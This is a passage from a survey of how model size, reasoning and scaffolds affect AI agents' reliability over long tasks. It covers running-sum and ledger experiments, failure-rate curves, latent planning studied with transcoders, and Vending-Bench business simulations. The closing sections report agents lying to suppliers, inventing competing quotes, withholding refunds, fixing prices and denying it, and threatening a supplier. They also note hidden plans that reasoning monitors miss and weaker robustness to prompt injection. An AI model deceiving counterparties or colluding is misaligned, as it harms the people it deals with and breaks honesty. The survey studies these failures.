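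A mistake can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3 models a 400-step ledger task, again without reasoning. At each step the model processes a record, flags it if it has appeared before, and writes a counter that goes up by one. In 20 runs of the 8-billion-parameter model, Serval altered one past answer so that the counter was 10 too high, and the model kept counting from the wrong number every time. Each of those later steps would be correct by Sinha and colleagues' measure, even though the agent's record stayed wrong. When each message included a reminder of the true count, every run returned to it within two steps.

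Serval's results by size agree with the running-sum experiment. After step 173, all 20 runs of the 8-billion-parameter model made at least one mistake in recognising duplicates, compared with 6 of 20 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 2 of 20 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The difference between the two larger models could be due to chance. Simple counting improved less consistently with size. It failed in 14 runs at 4 billion parameters, none at 8 or 14 billion, and 2 at 32 billion.

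The ledger also shows that a model's error rate can rise without the model deteriorating. The 8-billion-parameter model made more errors in recognising duplicates after step 200, but it still recognised records from 5 or 40 steps earlier just as reliably. The extra errors came from missing records it had seen much longer ago and from wrongly flagging new records as repeats. The task had become harder because the model had many more records to confuse with one another.

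### What reasoning adds to size

Writing out reasoning before answering removed self-conditioning in Qwen3. With reasoning mode on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. Both modes use the same weights, so model size can't explain the difference.

Developers train this mode with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at the task and may weaken the tendency to continue whatever pattern is in the input. But Qwen3 also drops its reasoning from earlier turns, so it works out each new turn afresh. Sinha and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it did not refer back to past answers. Even without reasoning, Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer when they gave it only the most recent turns. Part of the improvement may therefore come from limiting the model's input, which a scaffold can do. Dropping earlier turns suits a running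 sum, which needs only the last total, better than a software project in which an early decision still matters.

Prompting Gemma3 models to think step by step did not stop them from becoming less accurate as the researchers put more errors into the history. The comparison is imperfect because these models stopped reasoning unless their earlier reasoning stayed in the input, and the researchers had to generate that reasoning artificially. Telling models to check their previous answers had mixed results. The checks used up the available input length and introduced new arithmetic errors.

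Reasoning made an even larger difference when models had to do many steps in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list of words and searched for the longest list whose values it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, none of the models tested got beyond six words, including Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words, while DeepSeek-R1, the version of it trained to reason, managed more than 100.

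Closed models with reasoning did best in this 2025 test. The last column uses the horizon formula to work back from each result to the error rate it would imply if errors were independent and equally likely at every step.

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
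| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5's fivefold lead over Claude 4 Sonnet corresponds to roughly 99.99% versus 99.95% accuracy per step. The lead doesn't show how much size contributed, since the models come from different companies and also differ in training. The researchers ran only 20 to 50 samples for each frontier model, so small differences between models mean little.

Adding a list of numbers is a somewhat easy test, because a model could in theory do all the additions in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of two-by-two matrices, which are much harder to multiply in parallel. The models could not reliably multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but they handled considerably longer chains with it.

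The clearest evidence for an effect of size is that larger models complete more simple turns and are more accurate after a long, error-free history. Training models to reason accounts for their resistance to past errors and for most of the jump in steps per turn, as the two DeepSeek models show. When Sinha and colleagues gave reasoning models ten words per turn, the larger ones again lasted longer, so the benefits of size and reasoning can add up. A majority vote over many short answers, with the same total number of tokens, did not match the gain from reasoning, which shows that the gain depends on doing the computation in sequence.

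### Failure rates on realistic tasks

The steps in real tasks are not all equal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long record may reflect an agent's mistakes more than what the task requires. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, avoids this problem by measuring a task's length as the time a skilled person takes to do it.

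Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the constant-error idea to METR's data, using minutes of human working time instead of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute, its success rate falls exponentially with task length. The task length at which it succeeds half the time is its half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

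Under this model, the longest task an agent can do with 80% success should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, as long as the longest it can do with 50% success. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The model fit people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so with a constant failure rate they would succeed on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures.

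Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), where S is the success rate at task length t and s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1 and falls as the task proceeds if k is below 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

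The choice of curve has little effect on estimates near 50% success but a large effect at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of nearly nine minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about half a minute. METR's own curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull and gives a third estimate, so Ord calls the 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

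However, the measured failure rate can fall even if agents do not become more reliable as they work, because some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Ord himself raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% chance of failure in every minute and the other half 10%. The average chance is 5.5% in the first minute. After half an hour, the agent has failed at almost all the hard tasks, so the average among the tasks still in progress is only about 1.5%. The failure rate appears to fall by almost three quarters, although it never changed within any task.

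Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's cannot distinguish these explanations, even with unlimited data. Zhao instead uses repeated attempts at the same task. If the failure rate is constant within tasks, succeeding twice at a 30-minute task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a 60-minute task that is equally hard per minute. If the rate rises during a task, two successes at the 30-minute task are more likely, because neither attempt reaches the riskier second half hour.

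In METR's older data release, this test suggested a rising failure rate for all five of the most capable models, including GPT-5. Support was weaker in the newer release, where the strictest version of the test could be run for five leading models and suggested a rising rate for three. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the test no longer suggested a rising rate for any of the ten leading models. No model in either release showed a clearly falling rate.

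Zhao's test assumes that a long task behaves like a short one continued, and METR's data can't confirm that. Long tasks may be harder for agents than the extra time they take humans suggests. The half-life therefore remains a reasonable approximation for success rates near 50%, but it doesn't support claims about very high reliability or about how well agents recover. Ord observed that k barely changed as models improved, which suggests gradual progress, with newer agents failing less often at every length, but Zhao's objection applies to that inference too.

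### Sudden collapse when there is more to track

*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) reports much sharper failures, although task length was not the main cause. Song and Cai built three simulated environments in which an agent moves objects, navigates rooms or uses software tools in sequence. The agent keeps a written list of facts about its surroundings, and a program checks the list against the true state after every step. In the main experiment, they fixed the limit at 40 steps and varied how much the agent had to track and how many conditions each action depended on.

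In the object-moving puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with five items to track and never with 20 or more. Testing at finer intervals put the boundary at about 14. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate per item, a 95% success rate with five items would fall only to about 81% with 20. The error rate per item must therefore have risen as the agent had more to track. Song and Cai also found a statistically significant effect of task length, but they located the collapse by increasing the number of items.

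In 71% to 78% of the failed runs analysed near the boundary, the agent's list became unreliable before its first invalid action, typically two steps earlier. For Haiku 4.5 in the object puzzle, the list's average agreement with the true state fell from 84% three steps before that action to 39% when it occurred. A monitor that checked the list could therefore give some warning of a failure that looks abrupt from the outside.

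Song and Cai chose the object puzzle for their main tests partly because success in pilot runs had dropped by at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring settings. The other two environments did not meet all of the selection criteria. The result is therefore sharp partly because of how they chose the environment, and such sharpness may not be typical of agent tasks.

The paper's data also give little support to its claim that stronger models collapse later. The boundary was at 18.9 items for GPT-4o-mini, 15.6 for the larger GPT-4o, 14.0 for Haiku 4.5 and 9.8 for Llama-3 70B. A model's ability to keep track of a changing situation evidently depends on more than its size or general capability, but four models from three developers are too few to identify the other factors.

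More recent models still lose accuracy as tasks lengthen. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for working 3D worlds, which requires design as well as execution. On one of its tasks, Claude Fable 5.1's score dropped sharply at around five stages. In Anthropic's coding scaffold, Claude Code, its score declined more gradually, but at 13 stages it was only about a fifth of its score on short sequences. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra declined in much the same way on its own and held up best of all in OpenAI's scaffold, Codex CLI. A better scaffold can therefore help a model stay accurate over more stages without any change in its size or training.

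## How planning differs between small and large models

In the running-sum experiment, the researchers gave the models a finished plan to execute, but an agent usually has to make its own. The repair agent from the online-shop example has to decide which file to open first and predict what its edit will affect later. To learn how model size affects planning, researchers have traced activity inside networks and scored agents on tasks where they must work out the steps themselves.

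### Plans that a model does not write down

Many agents write out a plan before they act. A model may also prepare for a later word without writing anything about it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call this latent planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. People who monitor agents by reading their written reasoning would not see such a plan.

Both parts of their definition concern an internal representation, which is a pattern of activity in the network that stands for a particular word or concept. In forward planning, the representation causes the model to output that word or concept later. In backward planning, it also causes the model to output earlier words that suit the later one. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and this may cause it to output "Austin" two words later. But this isn't backward planning, because the model would output "is" first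 whatever the capital was.

The definition is stricter than earlier ones. Some researchers had trained a classifier to predict a model's later output from its internal activity, and took success as evidence of planning. But output can be predictable without planning, as when a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6. Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of these experiments, in which models continue a story by introducing an animal. For some models, the classifier predicted the animal fairly well. The researchers then replaced the activity at the end of the prompt with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to that animal less than 10% of the time, so most of what the classifier detected did not determine the output.

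### From "accountant" to "an"

The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. One prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is", and the expected continuation is "an accountant". The article "a" or "an" comes before the noun, so a model can choose it reliably only if it already has the noun in some form. About three quarters of the nouns in the test take "a", so only the "an" cases show whether a model does more than pick the more common article.

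Hanna and Ameisen looked inside the models using transcoders, auxiliary networks trained to imitate one component of each layer. A transcoder has very many units, called features, but only a few are active at a time, and each tends to respond to a single concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accounting become active at the word "is". These activate features that make "accountant" more likely, which in turn activate features that raise the probability of "an" relative to "a". The model then outputs "an", followed by "accountant".

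A program picked out the planning features for each prompt. A feature qualified if it was active at "is" and either made the planned word more likely or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. The researchers then set these features to zero in cases the model had got right, which lowered the probability of "an". Multiplying the features by five in cases the model had got wrong raised that probability sharply. Neither change had much effect where the right article was "a". Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

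Hanna and Ameisen tested whether boosting "accountant" also boosts "an" only because the network represents the two words similarly, with no planning involved. They boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect on "an" was much weaker, so most of it passes through the intermediate features that favour a particular article.

The two smallest models always chose the article "a". The share of "an" cases that models got right rose smoothly through the middle sizes and passed 80% at 14 billion parameters. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models already had part of the mechanism, and boosting their planning features corrected many of their mistakes. Far fewer of these features were active when they failed than when they succeeded. The two smallest models seldom had any of them active, while the largest had many active even when it chose the wrong article.

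A second task shows that small models fail even when they have the knowledge they need. Models had to complete sentences such as "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there", where the verb depends on a number that comes after it. Small models could do the subtraction but produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". Models with at least 8 billion parameters chose the right verb every time. In a Spanish version of the article task, even the largest model got at most 60% of the feminine articles right, and the researchers found few planning features. The size at which models succeed therefore depends on the task.

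### Rhymes without much preparation

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires planning only a word or so ahead. To test longer-range planning, Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first lines of 985 rhyming couplets to complete. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found such planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a "rabbit" feature determined the last word of a line and shaped the words leading up to it.

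The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, but it showed little sign of having planned the rhyme when it began the second line of a couplet. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line break made the model attend to the end of the first line and copy the sound to rhyme with.

The researchers tested for planning by suppressing the features for the original rhyme and amplifying those for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then ended the line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. The wording earlier in the line also changed, but the changes did not help the models reach the new rhyme. When the researchers removed the last word and had the models finish the line, still steering them towards the new rhyme, they produced it about as often with the original wording as with the altered one.

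The models showed hints of planning over short phrases. Amplifying a "night" feature while a model wrote a children's story could turn "She saw a cat and started to follow it" into "She saw a cat in the night". Larger models more often adapted the words before the target word to fit it, but only about 10% of the 14-billion-parameter model's outputs contained the target word, made sense and had wording adapted to it. The largest model whose internals were studied is small by current standards, so we can't tell from these results how far ahead a frontier model plans.

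### Finding a route through 1,665 tools

An agent's plans also depend on what its tools return. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 327 tasks built around the records of a simulated retailer. In one, the agent receives a delivery attempt's number and has to report which account paid for the purchase. No tool links the two directly. One route goes from the delivery attempt to the shipment, the order, a return request, its audit, the refund, the payment authorisation, the payment method and then the account. The request doesn't mention any of the records in between.

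The agent can't see the full list of 1,665 tools, so it has to search for them by the information it has, the information it wants, or both. Some search results are decoys that are described as unreliable. Every task needs at least five different tool calls, and the agent has 100 turns.

The third column below shows how much of the information that agents obtained from tools lay on a valid route to the answer.

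| Model | Tasks solved | Information on a valid route | Searches per tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 35% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.92% | 48% | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.75% | 62% | 1.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 41% | 1.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.96% | 60% | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 3.07% | 71% | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.90% | 73% | 2.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.08% | 66% | 2.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.06% | 91% | 1.59 |

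Liu and colleagues conclude that both model family and scale matter. But the gap of 74 percentage points between Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro can't be attributed to size, because Google has not published Gemini's size and the two models differ in age, data and training. The Llama comparison has a similar problem, since the two models come from different releases. GPT-5.4 and its Mini version look like a better pair, but more than half of Mini's tool calls were invalid, so it may have failed largely because it could not follow the tool format.

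Only the Qwen3 models offer a reasonable test of size. The 14-billion-parameter model solved three tasks and the 32-billion-parameter model solved nine, a small difference that could be due to chance. The share of relevant information rose much more clearly with size. In this range, greater size helped agents take useful steps but rarely helped them finish the task.

Qwen3-14B made about eleven tool calls per search, while Qwen3-32B searched more often than it called tools (last column). This suggests a change in strategy between the two sizes, but frequent searching does not require a large model, since the small Llama model also searched often. Qwen3-32B averaged only 12 turns per task. Given its ratio of searches to calls, that leaves fewer than five tool calls, too few to solve even the easiest tasks. Its low score is therefore partly due to attempts that ended too soon.

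Mistakes in single steps can't explain why the smallest Qwen3 model scored zero on the full tasks. When Liu and colleagues gave it 185 tasks that each needed only one tool, it solved 86%. If errors were independent, that rate would give about 47% success on five-step tasks and 26% on nine-step ones. The full tasks also require a model to work out which intermediate records it needs and keep track of those it has found.

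Weaker agents tended to search only forwards, from the information they had. Qwen3-14B made about 14 forward searches for every backward search, which starts from the information the agent wants. Across the ten models tested, those that searched backwards more often also solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.80). This resembles the internal results, in which backward planning developed later than forward planning. The similarity is only suggestive, because a search request is a visible action and the ten models differ in much besides size.

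Stronger models also had trouble changing their plans. In a harder version of the test, Liu and colleagues replaced useful tools with faulty or misleading ones but always left at least one route open. When only the longest route remained, GPT-5.4's success rate fell to 11.36%. More computation helped little. Most models gained less than five percentage points when the researchers told agents to keep exploring, up to five times per task, whenever they were about to stop with a wrong answer.

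The way agents failed varied by developer. When GPT-5.4 failed a standard task, it usually reported that it could not find the answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash usually kept searching until the run ended, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama-3.3-70B more often gave a wrong value. Someone comparing two of these models could easily mistake these differences for effects of scale.

### Training small models to plan

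Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training on text puts little pressure on a model to plan. Even if the model would have chosen "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies the correct "an", and the model predicts the next word from there. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may put more pressure on it to plan.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to plan trips. In their test environment, TravelPlanner, an agent uses six tools to look up flights, hotels and other details. Its itinerary counts as a success only if it follows every common-sense rule, such as not inventing a hotel, and meets the customer's budget and preferences.

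All three models first learned by imitating 1,198 successful runs from a stronger model. They then trained on about 1,000 new requests, using one of four rewards. The table gives their success rates on 1,000 test requests.

| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No travel training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Imitation only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Reward for each rule satisfied | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
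| Reward for each complete group of rules | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Reward only for complete success | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Detailed reward first, then complete success only | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Larger models did better under every reward, but the size of the gain varied. Going from 3 to 7 billion parameters added about 16 percentage points under the detailed reward, which gives credit for each rule, but only 7 under the staged reward, which changes partway through training. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged guidance, while the largest learns best from the simpler detailed reward. The result for the largest model is fairly clear, but at 1.5 billion parameters the staged reward leads the detailed one by less than two points, which could easily be chance.

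Training mattered more than size here. Kimi-K2.5, a far larger general model, succeeded on less than 15% of TravelPlanner requests, while the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on up to 35%. But the small models had been trained on the same kind of task with the same tools, and some of what they learned was specific to it. On seven sets of factual questions that required searching Wikipedia, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.9% after imitation training and 36.7% after training with the detailed reward, which had made it the best travel planner.

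Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba tried to teach more general habits to AgentFounder, an agent that researches questions on the web. They added a training stage before the usual fine-tuning, using about 300 billion tokens of material that included ways to break down a question, choices of which tool to use first, and alternative next steps. They could produce this material in bulk because generating it did not require running any tools.

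AgentFounder's accuracy was 20.4% with 1 billion parameters, 32.7% with 4 billion and 48.9% with 30 billion. Accuracy rose by roughly 20 points per tenfold increase in size over both intervals, with no sign of a threshold. The largest version activates only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it does no more computation per token than an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the 30-billion version scored 39.9%, ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 at 30.0%. These scores depend on reading and factual knowledge as well as planning, so they don't show how much each improved.

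### Threshold or gradual growth

These experiments support gradual growth in planning ability better than a common size threshold. The jumps are clearest where the score gives no partial credit. Before training on travel planning, the three Qwen2.5 models, from smallest to largest, satisfied 30%, 47% and 56% of the common-sense rules, but almost none of their plans passed every rule. The article test has a similar weakness, because it records only the model's first choice.

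Where a threshold does appear, different training can move or remove it. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the verb task with versions of Qwen3 that had not been trained to follow instructions. These models too could work out the number, but none of them, up to 14 billion parameters, was good at choosing "is". The instruction-trained versions had reached a perfect score at 8 billion parameters.

The best remaining evidence for a threshold is that the two smallest Qwen3 models showed almost no planning features. There may be a real change between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but the experiment tested no model between those sizes, and the transcoders may have missed weak features. Hanna and Ameisen expect models to learn planning case by case, starting with those that matter most for predicting text.

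Hanna and Ameisen's method can show that a representation causes an output, which a success rate cannot. But they applied it to short passages of text, so it misses plans that an agent builds up over many tool calls or keeps in written notes. Task scores cover the whole run but can be a poor measure of the planning behind it. In one PlanBench-XL run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the right payment code but still failed, because it took the code from the customer's default payment method without checking which method had paid for that order. An agent can also plan well and fail because it formats a tool call badly. Tracing features while an agent chooses its tools would help distinguish these cases, but Hanna and Ameisen note that few transcoders are publicly available for large models.

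## The same scaffold run with successive models in Minecraft and a simulated business

PlanBench-XL stops an agent after 100 turns. Other researchers run agents for thousands of steps on open-ended jobs, such as exploring a game or managing a small business. They keep the tools and memory the same and change only the model, so differences in behavior can't come from using different scaffolds. But the models are usually successive releases, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The shared scaffold may also suit one model better than another.

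Long runs show whether an agent is persistent, meaning that it keeps doing useful work even after something goes wrong. Continuing to run is not enough, because an agent can produce hundreds of messages without advancing its task.

### A Minecraft agent with a library of skills

In the video game Minecraft, players gather materials and make tools, and better tools give them access to rarer materials. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays the game by writing programs. It uses GPT-4 to propose each new task based on its surroundings, its possessions and its record of successes and failures. Its only overall goal is to discover as many different things as possible.

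GPT-4 then writes a program for the task. The scaffold runs it and returns any error messages so that GPT-4 can try again. A separate call to GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the scaffold stores the program and a description of it in a skill library. For each later task, the scaffold retrieves the five programs whose descriptions fit best, so that GPT-4 can build on them. The agent can therefore acquire skills without changes to the model's weights.

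With GPT-4 writing its programs, Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting. When the researchers replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 for that task alone, Voyager found fewer than a fifth as many, which they attribute to GPT-4's "quantum leap" in coding ability. But the two models differ in more than size. The count also exaggerates the difference in skill, because an agent that can't write a working program to make an iron tool misses every item that requires one.

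Changes to the scaffold had effects of similar size. Choosing tasks at random reduced the number of items by 93%, and removing the check that tasks were complete reduced it by 73%. Without the skill library, progress levelled off in the later stages. With the library, AutoGPT, another agent using GPT-4, completed some tasks in a new world that it had otherwise always failed.

### Running a vending machine

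*Vending-Bench*, by the founders of the AI agent testing company Andon Labs (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches for wholesalers, orders goods by email and waits a few days for delivery. A second agent, which stands in for a human worker, follows its instructions to stock the machine, set prices and collect cash. Another model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from price, product variety, weather and day of the week.

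The model receives the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history. It can save information in a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries, and a database searchable by meaning. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens. The score is the agent's final net worth, which includes its cash, any money still in the machine, and unsold stock at the wholesale price.

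Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person do the task once, for five hours. The last two columns give the average simulated day when sales stopped and the average day when the 30,000-token window filled up.

| Model | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Sales stopped | Window full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 | 51 |
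| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67 (end of run) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 104 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 118 | 25 | 111 |

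Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, but it made money in only three of its five runs, compared with four for o3-mini. Each model also had a run in which it sold nothing. The human baseline is weak because it comes from a single run, which can't show how much people vary.

A failed run can look nearly acceptable when judged by net worth. Simulated time advances only when the agent uses a tool, so an agent that stops working and only writes messages pays almost no fees. Sonnet's lowest result was only $24 below its starting balance. The number of units sold is a better sign of whether an agent kept the business going.

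The table gives little support to the idea that larger models are more persistent. Developers keep the models' exact sizes secret, but they sell some as smaller, cheaper versions of others. Sonnet did far better than Haiku, but GPT-4o mini earned more than GPT-4o, and the two Gemini 1.5 models finished almost level. Gemini 2.0 Pro came last, though its mean and minimum are identical, which suggests that its figures come from a single run.

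### Misread deliveries

Most breakdowns began when the agent tried to stock the machine before the goods had arrived. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its assistant to fill the machine. The goods didn't arrive until later in the day, so the assistant reported an error. The agent could have recovered by checking again that evening, but it often treated the error as a disaster.

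In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent wrongly concluded that ten days without sales would end the simulation, and announced that it was closing the business. When the daily fee continued, it emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. The scaffold repeatedly prompted it to carry on, and the agent replied that the business no longer existed. It was still replying this way 80 messages later, and its last message was empty.

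The worst o3-mini run began with the same mistake about a delivery. The agent later spent about 1,300 messages, most of the run, writing that it was using the tool to advance to the next day without ever issuing the command in the required format. Claude 3.5 Haiku used its tools, but mainly to threaten a supplier who had delivered the goods, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

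These loops resemble the self-conditioning in the running-sum experiment, in which mistakes in a model's history led to more mistakes. The input window may have filled with the agent's own statements that the business had failed. Backlund and Petersson did not edit the histories to test this.

Some agents did recover. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure by message 245 and did nothing useful for most of the next 800 messages. It then noticed the date on a delivery email, had the machine restocked and made some sales. In Sonnet's best run, the agent checked its finances every day, tracked sales of each product and noticed that sales rose at weekends, a pattern the human had missed.

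Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini with no daily fee, which should have made the business easier to sustain. Sales did not rise, and the agent often just waited for the next day.

### Whether a full window causes the breakdowns

Models handle long inputs less well, but a growing history seems to explain little of why agents fail late in a run. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's window filled with the day its sales stopped, and the correlation across the nine models was only 0.167. Sonnet sold goods for another 51 days on average after its window had filled and its input had stopped growing.

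This is good evidence that growing input alone did not cause the failures, but it does not rule out memory limits, although the paper's abstract suggests it does. Once the context window is full, the agent starts losing its oldest messages. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point, five within about two weeks, as one might expect if forgetting had hurt them.

A second test counts against forgetting as the main cause. GPT-4o mini did best with a 10,000-token window, worse with 30,000, and worst with 60,000, although the results varied widely between runs. Forgetting also doesn't easily explain the transcripts, in which many agents made mistakes about a delivery email they had only recently received.

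Better memory tools might not have helped. Sonnet wrote a long summary to its scratchpad every day but never read any of them. GPT-4o mini did not use its memory tools noticeably more when its context window was smaller.

### Higher balances in the second version

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a full simulated year and scores agents only on their final money balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the other changes are dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. Agents also have tools for notes and reminders. Because the task changed so much, scores from the two versions are not comparable.

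The table lists models in order of release, with average balances over five runs. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 come from the business magazine Inc., and the others come from Andon Labs' September 2026 leaderboard.

| Model | Mean final balance | Reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
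| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |

The best balance nearly tripled between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is large, but one record result is not enough to show a break in the trend. The balances of Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 are too close to rank the two models. Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, roughly four times Astra's balance, but no one has confirmed this by running the business for the full simulated year.

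Balances this high suggest that the agents traded profitably for much longer than the 2025 agents did. But a mean doesn't show how many runs broke down, and agents can also earn more by bargaining better. If an agent that sells a drink for $2 negotiates the wholesale price down from $1 to 50 cents, its profit per sale rises by half, even if it is no more persistent. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, likewise cautions that final outcomes do little to explain why agents succeed or fail.

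Two later Claude models scored below Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also paid about twice as much for its goods and often left the machine mostly empty. The agent was still active, rewriting the same strategy document about a hundred times per run, but much of that activity didn't help the business.

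Opus 4.8's losses to fraud fit a finding in its system card, the document in which Anthropic reports a model's test results. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, including tests of prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains hidden instructions.

Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens at the "Max" reasoning setting as at "High", but earned much less. Andon Labs suggests that the extra reasoning filled the context window sooner, so the scaffold condensed the agent's history more often and lost details. It found more than twice as many condensations at "Max". The extra reasoning may also have reduced the balance directly, if the simulation charges for tokens. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the prompt tells agents that a million output tokens cost $100.

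Claude Fable 5 showed a different pattern, scoring well below Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Frequent condensation therefore can't explain every case where a newer model does worse.

### Lies to suppliers and agreements on prices

Stronger agents also began to deceive suppliers and customers. Andon Labs found such conduct more often in Opus 4.6 than in earlier models, according to Inc. In transcripts quoted on the website Claude World, the agent told one supplier that it bought only from them, although it had ordered from others, and got a 40% discount. It also made up competing price quotes. In its review of the year, it listed not paying refunds among its successful strategies and estimated the savings at hundreds of dollars.

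In Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another, Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals to a price-fixing agreement. Futurism reports that it also directed competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later in the simulation.

The first version of Vending-Bench had no refund demands and no rival machines, so its agents couldn't do some of these things. But lack of opportunity can't explain everything, since Andon Labs quotes Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, rejecting collusion on the grounds that integrity mattered more than short-term profit.

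Misconduct did not increase steadily with later releases either. Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8, which still fixed prices, but less often than its predecessors. When it declined to collude, it usually cited the risk of punishment rather than ethics. Fable 5, a later model, lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In other Andon Labs business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a difference that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

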